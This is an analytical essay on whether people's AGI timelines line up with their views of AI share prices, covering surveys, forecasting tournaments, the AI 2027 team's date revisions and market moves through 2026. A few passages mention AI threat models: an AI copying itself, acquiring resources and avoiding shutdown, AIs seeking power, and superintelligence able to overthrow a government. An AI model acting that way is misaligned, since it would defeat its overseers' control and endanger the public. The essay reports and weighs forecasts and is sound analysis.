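No published grouping covers share prices, so comparing views on prices with views on timelines requires matching people's separate statements. In the grid below, "early" means that AGI is more likely than not by the end of 2035. The Metaculus and safety leaders' medians fall before that cutoff, and the LEAP and AI Impacts medians fall after it. The brackets give the date of each person's statement about AGI, if there is one, followed by the date of their statement about prices.

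| | Some AI assets are overpriced | AI assets are worth the money |
|---|---|---|
| Early AGI | Hassabis (October 2026; November 2025), Altman on start-ups (August 2026; August 2025) | Huang (September 2026; November 2025), Musk (January 2026; summer 2026), Altman on OpenAI (August 2026; September 2026) |
| Late AGI | Yarrow Bouchard (December 2025 for both), probably Gary Marcus (December 2025; August 2025) | Andrew Ng, with exceptions (2024; November 2025) |
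| No date for AGI | Ken Griffin (October 2026), Jared Bernstein and Gary Gensler (November 2026) | Andy Jassy (April 2026), Jon Gray (November 2026) |

Several of these placements are uncertain. Hassabis was talking about private companies when he said there was "obviously a bubble" (Sources, *No one knows how the AI bubble will pop*), so he may think listed shares are fairly priced. Altman appears twice because he expected investors in tiny start-ups to lose money but thought OpenAI's own spending would pay off. Musk's placement is inferred from his promise to SpaceX's investors of $1 trillion in annual revenue before the end of the decade. Amodei is missing because he warned about spending, not share prices.

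Marcus has ruled out AGI only for 2026 and 2027, so his position is compatible with AGI arriving in 2030. He is clearer about the market, which he told Fortune (2025) reminded him of the cartoon coyote who runs off a cliff and hangs in midair before he falls.

The grouping depends heavily on where the line is drawn. Karpathy's "about 10 years" falls almost exactly on it, and the ranges given by Hinton and Sutskever run from 2030 to 2045. Even LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, falls slightly on the early side. Others have given a date without defining what they are predicting. The investor Nathan Benaich predicts "AGI 2027" in his *State of AI Report*, but *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that Benaich doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to say for certain whether he was right.

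Statements about prices also go out of date faster than statements about AGI. 虎嗅网's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026) reports that Nvidia's market value fell by 46% in seven weeks. Someone who thought in early October that Nvidia was worth 60% of its price would have had to consider it slightly underpriced by early December, even if their estimate of its value hadn't changed.

### The best argument for each position

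Early AGI followed by a crash is the least familiar combination, and the best argument for it is competition. The economist Jason Furman told Krugman in *bubbel trubbel* (2026) that nothing seems to hold customers to one AI model. If you complain to Claude about your bills, he said, it will suggest ChatGPT and help you move your files. Older models are also good enough for most purposes. If three companies reach AGI within months of one another, customers can pick the cheapest, and the price of AGI will fall towards the cost of running it.

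A crash could also come from bad timing. *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors Betting on Endless AI* (Duprey, 2026) reports that on 16 November Altman said many chipmakers were each assuming that OpenAI and Anthropic would buy most of their output. If three chipmakers each plan to supply half of OpenAI's orders, their combined plans total 150% of those orders, and a third of the chips will need another buyer. Altman still expected demand for computing to grow in the long run.

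The best argument for early AGI at a fair price is the one that justified the imaginary AI company's valuation, a small chance of an enormous prize, and Furman applied it to Anthropic. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed. Suppose it would be worth $30 trillion today if it were certain to dominate the world economy, and $0.5 trillion otherwise. The chance of domination that justifies the price is

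(1.5 − 0.5) / (30 − 0.5) = 3.4%.

A large enough potential payoff can justify any share price. Landymore (2026), in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*, reports that SpaceX has told investors it might eventually make $26.5 trillion from AI, more than China's GDP. One check is to add up the chances of total dominance implied by each company's share price. Only one company can dominate everything, so if the total is more than 100%, at least some of the prices are too high.

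Yarrow Bouchard argues that AGI is far off and AI shares are overpriced in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bouchard looked for analysts' reports on AI companies and found none that took AGI seriously. Even the optimists expected better spreadsheets, online shopping and customer service, and Bouchard thinks the products are too unreliable to meet those expectations. Ken Griffin, who runs the hedge fund Citadel, is less dismissive of the technology but says investors are "almost certainly" in a bubble, pointing to companies' very uneven success in getting value from AI (TechSpot, *Citadel's Ken Griffin says investors are "almost certainly" in an AI bubble*, 2026).

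Part of Bouchard's case, that generative AI wasn't making a profit, has weakened since the post because Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. Bouchard also thinks a crash would be a strong sign that people had been too optimistic about what AI can do, but it would be only a weak sign, because competition or debt could cause the same crash while the technology kept improving.

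A reader who replied to Bouchard made the best argument for the remaining cell, slow progress with lasting profits. New models could be extremely valuable without replacing anyone if they made most office workers much more productive. Slow progress might even benefit shareholders, since established companies would have time to sell AI to their existing customers before something better made it obsolete. Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, holds a similar view. He expects slower progress than the heads of AI companies do, and wrote in his newsletter in November 2025 that investors were putting too little money into AI applications, though he thought there could be a bubble in the data centres used to train models.

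Gray, president of the investment firm Blackstone, has given no date for AGI. According to *High Alert* (The Transcript, 2026), he accepts that investors will waste money on some start-ups and data centres but thinks the negativity "has gone too far". The weak point in this position is how long the chips last. If customers take ten years to adopt AI and chips last five, companies will have to buy a second set before the first has paid for itself.

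Some people don't fit any camp. Bernstein, an economist who calls AI "probably a bubble", also expects it to raise productivity significantly, perhaps transformationally. Furman says he takes different sides of the argument on different days. He called Tesla's shares a bubble in April 2017, and they have since risen by about 2,000%.

### How to tell a camp from a line across a continuum

Clustering software sorts people into groups with similar answers, and it will always return groups, whether or not any exist. Suppose 1,000 people give AGI dates spread evenly from 2030 to 2130. Asked for two groups, a common method will split them near 2080. The variance of an even spread of width L is L²/12, and each half has a width of L/2, so the variance within each group is

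(L/2)² / 12 = L²/48,

a quarter of what it was. An analyst could truthfully report that two groups "explain 75% of the variation", although the line between them is arbitrary.

Two peaks in the data, with few people in between, would be better evidence of separate camps. But the combined answers of two equally large groups with the same bell-shaped spread show two peaks only when the groups' averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Groups centred on 2032 and 2042, each with a standard deviation of six years, would show a single peak.

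Peaks can also appear where there are no groups. Suppose everyone is nearly certain of their own date for AGI, and the dates are spread evenly over two centuries. Almost everyone will then put the chance of AGI by 2100 close to 0% or 100%, which looks like two opposing camps. An analyst can avoid this mistake by looking for peaks in people's median years instead of in their probabilities for a single year.

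The analyst also checks whether the camps are stable by clustering two random halves of the sample separately and using each result to sort everyone. The score is the share of pairs of people that both results put in the same camp or both put in different camps. Two unrelated fifty-fifty splits would agree on about half of all pairs, so the score has to be well above 50%. Even a high score isn't enough by itself to show that separate camps exist, because evenly spread positions will also split near the middle every time.

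The last requirement is that people's answers to different questions are correlated. Correlation alone doesn't establish a camp, because answers would also be correlated if optimism about AI varied smoothly from person to person and more optimistic people gave earlier dates and higher valuations. A convincing camp would pass all three tests, preferably in a second survey that recruited people differently.

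### Whether the surveys show camps

AI Impacts' question about automating all occupations is the best candidate for two peaks, because the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty. Confident respondents with evenly spread dates would also produce this pattern. AI Impacts combined answers from two forms of the question, which can create peaks too. Adamczewski's analysis doesn't settle whether the median years have two peaks within each form.

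Wide disagreement doesn't show that experts form camps either. A quarter of Karger's economists gave slow AI progress a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. If their answers had been spread evenly from 0% to 100%, those figures would have been 25% and 75%, so the published quartiles give no sign of a gap in the middle. On the LEAP panel, computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers made similar forecasts, so profession doesn't divide them into camps.

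The safety leaders polled in February 2026 look like a group, since every date they gave falls by 2045. But combining them with a sample of cautious economists would produce two peaks just because the respondents were recruited from two places. Yes-or-no questions can also make opinion look more divided than it is. When Bank of America surveyed fund managers, 44% said AI shares were in a bubble and 45% said they weren't, but a manager who was 51% sure of a bubble and one who was 49% sure would have been counted on opposite sides.

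In surveys that asked the same people two relevant questions, many respondents were neither simply believers nor simply sceptics. At least a third of Bloomberg's respondents were optimistic about company results but not about the spending, and at least 32% of the World Economic Forum's chief economists expected AI to raise productivity but US AI shares to fall.

No published survey appears to have asked the same people when AGI will arrive, how much AI will earn and whether AI shares are overpriced. LEAP has come closest, asking its panel for AGI dates, AI's share of working hours and the value per employee of AI companies, but not whether that value is justified. The AI Digest asked 421 people about HLMI and AI companies' revenue but not share prices, while Bank of America asks about share prices and spending but not AGI.

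LEAP could fill the gap by adding one question and publishing how each person's answers relate to one another. A sample of about 85 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3, and the panel is several times that size. Until someone collects this data, the claim that people with early timelines worry less about prices rests on a few famous examples, and the grid shows that Hassabis and Altman are partial exceptions.

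### Doomers, boosters and sceptics

The popular labels mix up forecasts with hopes and fears. "Doomer" usually means someone who thinks AI could destroy humanity. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces interviews with 20 people who study or promote AI safety, notes that many people called doomers would rather be known as AI safety advocates. Their opponents use the "doomer" label most. In 2025 David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users.

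Critics often take the word to imply a belief that AGI is imminent, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell told Obsolete that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Most of the people interviewed had moved their dates slightly later over the previous year but were no less worried. They saw talk of a bubble as a minor setback. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, written for people who work on AI safety, goes further and argues that today's language models don't look close to AGI.

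"Accelerationists" want AI to advance faster, and some use the word proudly, but they don't necessarily expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on the accelerationist side, called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, so his timelines are later than those of many of the people he was attacking. Researchers in "AI ethics" tend to favour regulation, as the doomers do, but think people have exaggerated the speed of progress.

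Critics use "booster" for someone who talks up AI, and hardly anyone uses the word for themselves. It can refer to a forecast, a sales pitch or both, so it fits an executive who talks up AI whether or not they believe in an early date.

"Sceptic" is the vaguest of these labels, because it leaves open what the person doubts. Fisher and Severini admit that their sceptics have never been an organised camp. People often call Narayanan and Kapoor sceptics because of *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which they argue against treating AI as a separate, superintelligent species. But their examples of "normal" technology include electricity and the internet, and they now call advanced AI transformative. They doubt that society will change as fast as the technology, which is compatible with early AGI and with either view of share prices.

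## Which evidence has changed people's positions

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagree about AI and given them weeks or months to persuade one another, but hardly anyone changed their minds. Several well-known forecasters have repeatedly changed their predicted dates for AGI, sometimes by years, mostly because of new models and measurements rather than an opponent's arguments.

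### Two experiments in persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose early forecasts the Forecasting Research Institute has since checked for accuracy, was also an attempt to produce agreement. Over four months in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages. They forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally with access to other teams' reasoning. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the rules rewarded people both for their own accuracy and for arguments that made others more accurate.

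Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that the tournament's design would combine the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill into one good forecast. But by the end, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" after the participants had exchanged millions of words. They disagreed more about AI than about any other risk.

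Participants also had to forecast nuclear war, climate change and other dangers, so they may not have spent long enough on AI. The institute therefore ran a smaller study on AI alone in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 AI experts who were worried about the technology and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Each spent 25 to 100 hours on the project, and both groups learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group still gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

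The two groups also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them. The worried experts would worry less if years of progress passed without one. But the Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to close only about one point of the 20-point gap. Most of the other questions mattered to just one side. The worried experts wanted to know how research on controlling AI would go, while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and AIs caught seeking power.

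Evidence can move both sides without bringing them together. If a forecaster's beliefs are consistent, today's probability is the average of what they would believe after each possible answer:

P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe, if yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe, if no)

In a hypothetical example, an expert thinks the answer to a question is 50% likely to be yes, and would put the risk at 26% after a yes and 14% after a no. Their forecast today is therefore 20%. A sceptic thinks a yes is only 10% likely, and would put the risk at 1% after a yes and 0.02% after a no, so their forecast today is about 0.12%. If the answer is yes, both become more worried, but the gap between their forecasts grows from about 20 percentage points to 25.

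The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so they were probably harder to persuade than most. The two groups were closer on longer-term questions. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would have severe effects on humanity within a thousand years, including extinction or a large fall in population or well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes the sceptics' figure as striking. Much of the dispute is therefore about speed, which people who forecast AGI dates have had to reconsider several times since.

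### How the AI 2027 team moved its dates

The best-documented changes of mind are those of Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. The title led many readers to think the group was sure of the year. In a note added in November 2025, the group explains that 2027 was only their most likely single year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

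The most likely year in a forecast can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the total passes 50% only in 2030. When the team published a new model at the end of 2025, the *Guardian* and other newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new model's median, and the team's organisation, the AI Futures Project, complained about the mismatch. The newspapers were right that the dates had moved later, but comparing like with like gives a smaller change.

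The original forecasts were also extremely uncertain. In *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". A company has one when it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Three forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, answered the same question.

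| Forecaster, April 2025 | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

These ranges are so wide that a forecaster can move a median by several years without contradicting the original forecast, and nobody will be able to say for decades that Lifland's range was wrong.

In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz explains why FutureSearch's date was later. Its forecasters agreed with the others about when AI would master a set of research problems with clear scores, but expected more delay after that. They added 39 months: 8 for AI to learn to work on very large programs, 14 for it to manage without tests that check its work, 7 for it to become cheap and fast enough, and 10 for unforeseen difficulties. In late 2026, forecasters still disagree about the largest item, work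 that a computer can't easily check.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland have also published median dates for AGI, which they define as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 dates below come from subtracting the announced shift of about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
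| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Models of progress in coding |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; "downlift" |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in the scenario; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 |

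"Downlift" probably refers to METR's finding in July 2025 that AI had slowed experienced developers down. If so, one experiment with 16 people helped to move a prominent forecast by two years. According to his older notes, Lifland moved his median from 2060 to 2050 in 2022 because he had badly underestimated AI's scores on two tests. In mid-2024 he moved it from 2038 to 2035, partly, he thinks, because he had been spending time with people who expected AGI sooner.

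The later dates forecast in early 2026 came partly from an assumption that AI would speed up research less than previously expected before coding was fully automated. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because of this assumption. METR challenged it eleven months later in its report on Anthropic.

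### New evidence and new yardsticks

Some of these revisions also changed the milestone the team was forecasting. By 2026 it had replaced the superhuman coder as its main milestone with the "automated coder", which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The new milestone is easier to reach because it doesn't require 30 times the speed, so the difference between a 2025 date for the older milestone and a 2026 date for the newer one doesn't only reflect a change of mind.

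The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is detailed enough to separate some of the reasons two forecasters shortened their timelines. Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They switched to METR's revised time horizons, added new models and concluded that horizons were doubling faster. Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4.

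Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder from an 80% time horizon of three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The difference is log<sub>2</sub>(3), or about 1.6, doublings, so at 4 months per doubling this change alone brings his date forward by about 6 months, roughly a third of his total shift. The change depends on his judgment of what the measurement means, and another forecaster could accept all of METR's data without making it.

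By August the team preferred to forecast from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which AI can replace the programmers, and d is the doubling time, then

time remaining = d × log<sub>2</sub>[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, U was 20 and d was 5 months, which gives 5 × log<sub>2</sub>(19), or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives a date of about May 2028. But if AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast (u = 1.2), the highest figure in the range from METR's second developer trial, the wait would be 33 months. Kokotajlo thought that trial understated the benefit, for the reasons METR had given, and put more weight on an Anthropic staff survey in which the average answer was 4.

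In the August update, the team also said that its forecasts would from then on assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. It had previously been unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing development. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance by a certain date if nobody slows development and 10% if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown is 25% likely. Their overall chance is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40%. If they switch to publishing the forecast without a slowdown, the published number rises to 50% although they have no new evidence.

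### November 2026

On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and five days later the AI 2027 team announced the largest change yet to its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Team members also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

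METR had guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which the team converts into a speed-up of 1.7 times. That matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. By the same calculation, AI's contribution could be as low as 1.2 times or as high as 2.4.

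The team then tried several ways of projecting when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the main model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

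The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them depend on information from one company. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion. Outsiders also have to trust METR, which says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

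Others shortened their timelines in the same fortnight. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. His reasons include METR's report and AI's progress in mathematics and other fields where computers can check the answers. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board, told him in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), that without a slowdown there was a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. The mathematician Olle Häggström was already shortening his timelines, and in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) he says the Christiano interview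 pushed him further.

These announcements carry less weight than the same number of independent ones. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working with him on much of his essay. Häggström was responding to Christiano, and nearly everyone was responding to METR. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks many people were also reacting late to evidence they should have accepted months before, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things about their own pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, approves of the direction in which people's views have moved but worries that some have gone too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and complains that people mix up very different milestones, such as AI running AI research and AI taking over.

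Karthik Tadepalli changed his mind in the opposite direction. He had written an explanation of METR's report that largely confirmed its findings, but he became less comfortable with that position as he thought about it. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the report is evidence about how fast AI can automate AI research, but not about whether the resulting AI will master everything else. People with long timelines usually think progress will stall at that step, because data from other fields is hard to collect, so the report gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic's researchers are moving faster partly because they have more computing power for experiments.

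But the disagreement has narrowed in places. Ege Erdil, who had argued that AGI was several decades away, debated Kokotajlo at the end of November. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) expected an argument but found that they agreed on a lot. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is still 2040. They agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different and that either would justify serious preparation.

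### August 2025 and the fear that AI would fail

Investors also began to change their positions in August 2025. The release of GPT-5, Altman's remark about overexcited investors, the MIT report and a fall in technology shares came within a few weeks of each other. Nobody can say how much each event contributed to the fall, and the popular explanation that the MIT report caused it is mostly a guess based on timing.

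GPT-5 did affect some forecasters. Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 that month after talking with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had concluded in a written assessment of GPT-5 that the fastest forecasts for 2025 were wrong. The disappointment investors talked about was different. Greenblatt was asking whether progress had been faster than its usual trend, while the MIT report was about whether companies could make money from the tools they already had.

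### February 2026 and the fear that AI would work

Six months later, investors feared the opposite. Anthropic and OpenAI released more capable coding agents in early February, and shares in software companies fell because investors thought customers might use AI instead of buying software. Later that month Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published a scenario written as a report from June 2028. In it, AI agents have replaced so many office workers that unemployment has passed 10%. People who have lost well-paid jobs spend less, businesses respond by cutting costs with more AI, and share prices fall by more than a third. Citrini presented this as a possibility to prepare for, not a forecast, but software shares fell again.

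A share can lose a lot of value this way before the company loses any customers. If a software company pays a dividend of $1 and its investors require an 8% return and expect 4% annual growth, the simple valuation formula gives a share price of $1 / (0.08 − 0.04) = $25. If investors lower their growth forecast to 2%, the price falls by a third, to $16.67, even though this year's dividend hasn't changed. The profits might go to the makers of the agents instead, but OpenAI and Anthropic were still private, so the stock market showed the losses more clearly than any gains.

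In this case, capability news moved both investors and forecasters. Coding agents frightened software investors, and in April Kokotajlo and Lifland cited the same agents among their reasons for moving their AGI dates earlier. The fall in software shares and the earlier dates both reflected higher expectations of AI, so it would be a mistake to read the February fall as the start of an AI bubble bursting. The Citrini scenario was weaker evidence than the agents, because it was an argument about what better AI might lead to and contained no new information about how good AI was.

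### Falling shares and famous proofs

News about money and news about AI's capabilities contrasted most sharply in the autumn of 2026. Shares in Nvidia, Chinese AI companies and Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell, but Anthropic successfully sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. In the same weeks, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis and settled other famous conjectures.

These price moves don't show that investors share a single view of AI. Alphabet's investors could have been worried about its spending, rivals' models or something else in its business, and chipmakers and model developers can do well at different times. A change in bond yields, which fund managers had ranked as the top risk in September and October, would affect all these companies.

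Alpöge announced the Riemann proof on 20 November, after the AI 2027 team, Patel and Christiano had all given their new forecasts, so the proof can't have been their reason. Patel was relying on earlier results in mathematics. The proof can't have influenced the fund managers either, because Bank of America surveyed them from 6 to 12 November. They could have read about METR's report, which AP covered on 5 November, but the survey didn't ask whether they had.

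### Whether the same news moved the same people

Fear of a bubble eased the first time timelines shortened, but not the second. The popular division into believers and sceptics implies that it should have eased both times.

| Period | AGI dates | Views of AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | Later: Kokotajlo, Metaculus | 54% of fund managers saw a bubble in October |
| February–April 2026 | Earlier: Kokotajlo, Lifland, Metaculus | 44% saw a bubble in February |
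| November 2026 | Earlier: Kokotajlo, Lifland, Patel | 34% named an AI bubble as the top risk, up from 23% in October |

Timelines shortened while fear of a bubble rose in November 2026, but the rows describe different people. The forecasters cited the speed of research. Lamont raised his estimate of a bubble because companies were selling shares, and fund managers cut their technology holdings as more of them expected lower spending. The group of fund managers also changed between surveys, and the November figure comes from a different question than the earlier two. Three episodes would be too few to establish a pattern even with perfect data.

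The most quoted forecasters also give an exaggerated impression of how much experts in general have moved. LEAP's experts raised their expectations of AI's impact only slightly between summer 2025 and spring 2026, though that was before METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the report moved many people towards shorter timelines. But people who announce a change of mind are easier to notice than those who read the report and kept their old date. A new LEAP round with the AGI question would show how common such changes were.

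Some AGI forecasts directly use AI companies' revenue, rather than their share prices, as evidence. In April 2026 the AI 2027 team cited the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had reached annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. By August, revenue was one of three measures in the team's model. The team found that a leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and was rising by about 15 points a year. The AI Futures Project expected Anthropic's annual revenue growth to slow from tenfold to between fivefold and sevenfold.

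Its third-quarter growth was slightly below that range, which by itself gave the team a small reason to move its dates later. In November, the team instead moved them much earlier, and none of its simple projections used revenue, so METR's evidence about research speed clearly had more influence.

A fall in share prices could still change timelines if it made companies spend less on computing. Tadepalli's point about experiments is relevant because, if extra computing power is behind much of Anthropic's acceleration, the company can keep up its pace only while it can pay for more. Investors who refused to fund that computing power would then delay AGI, even if they had no opinion about when it was coming.
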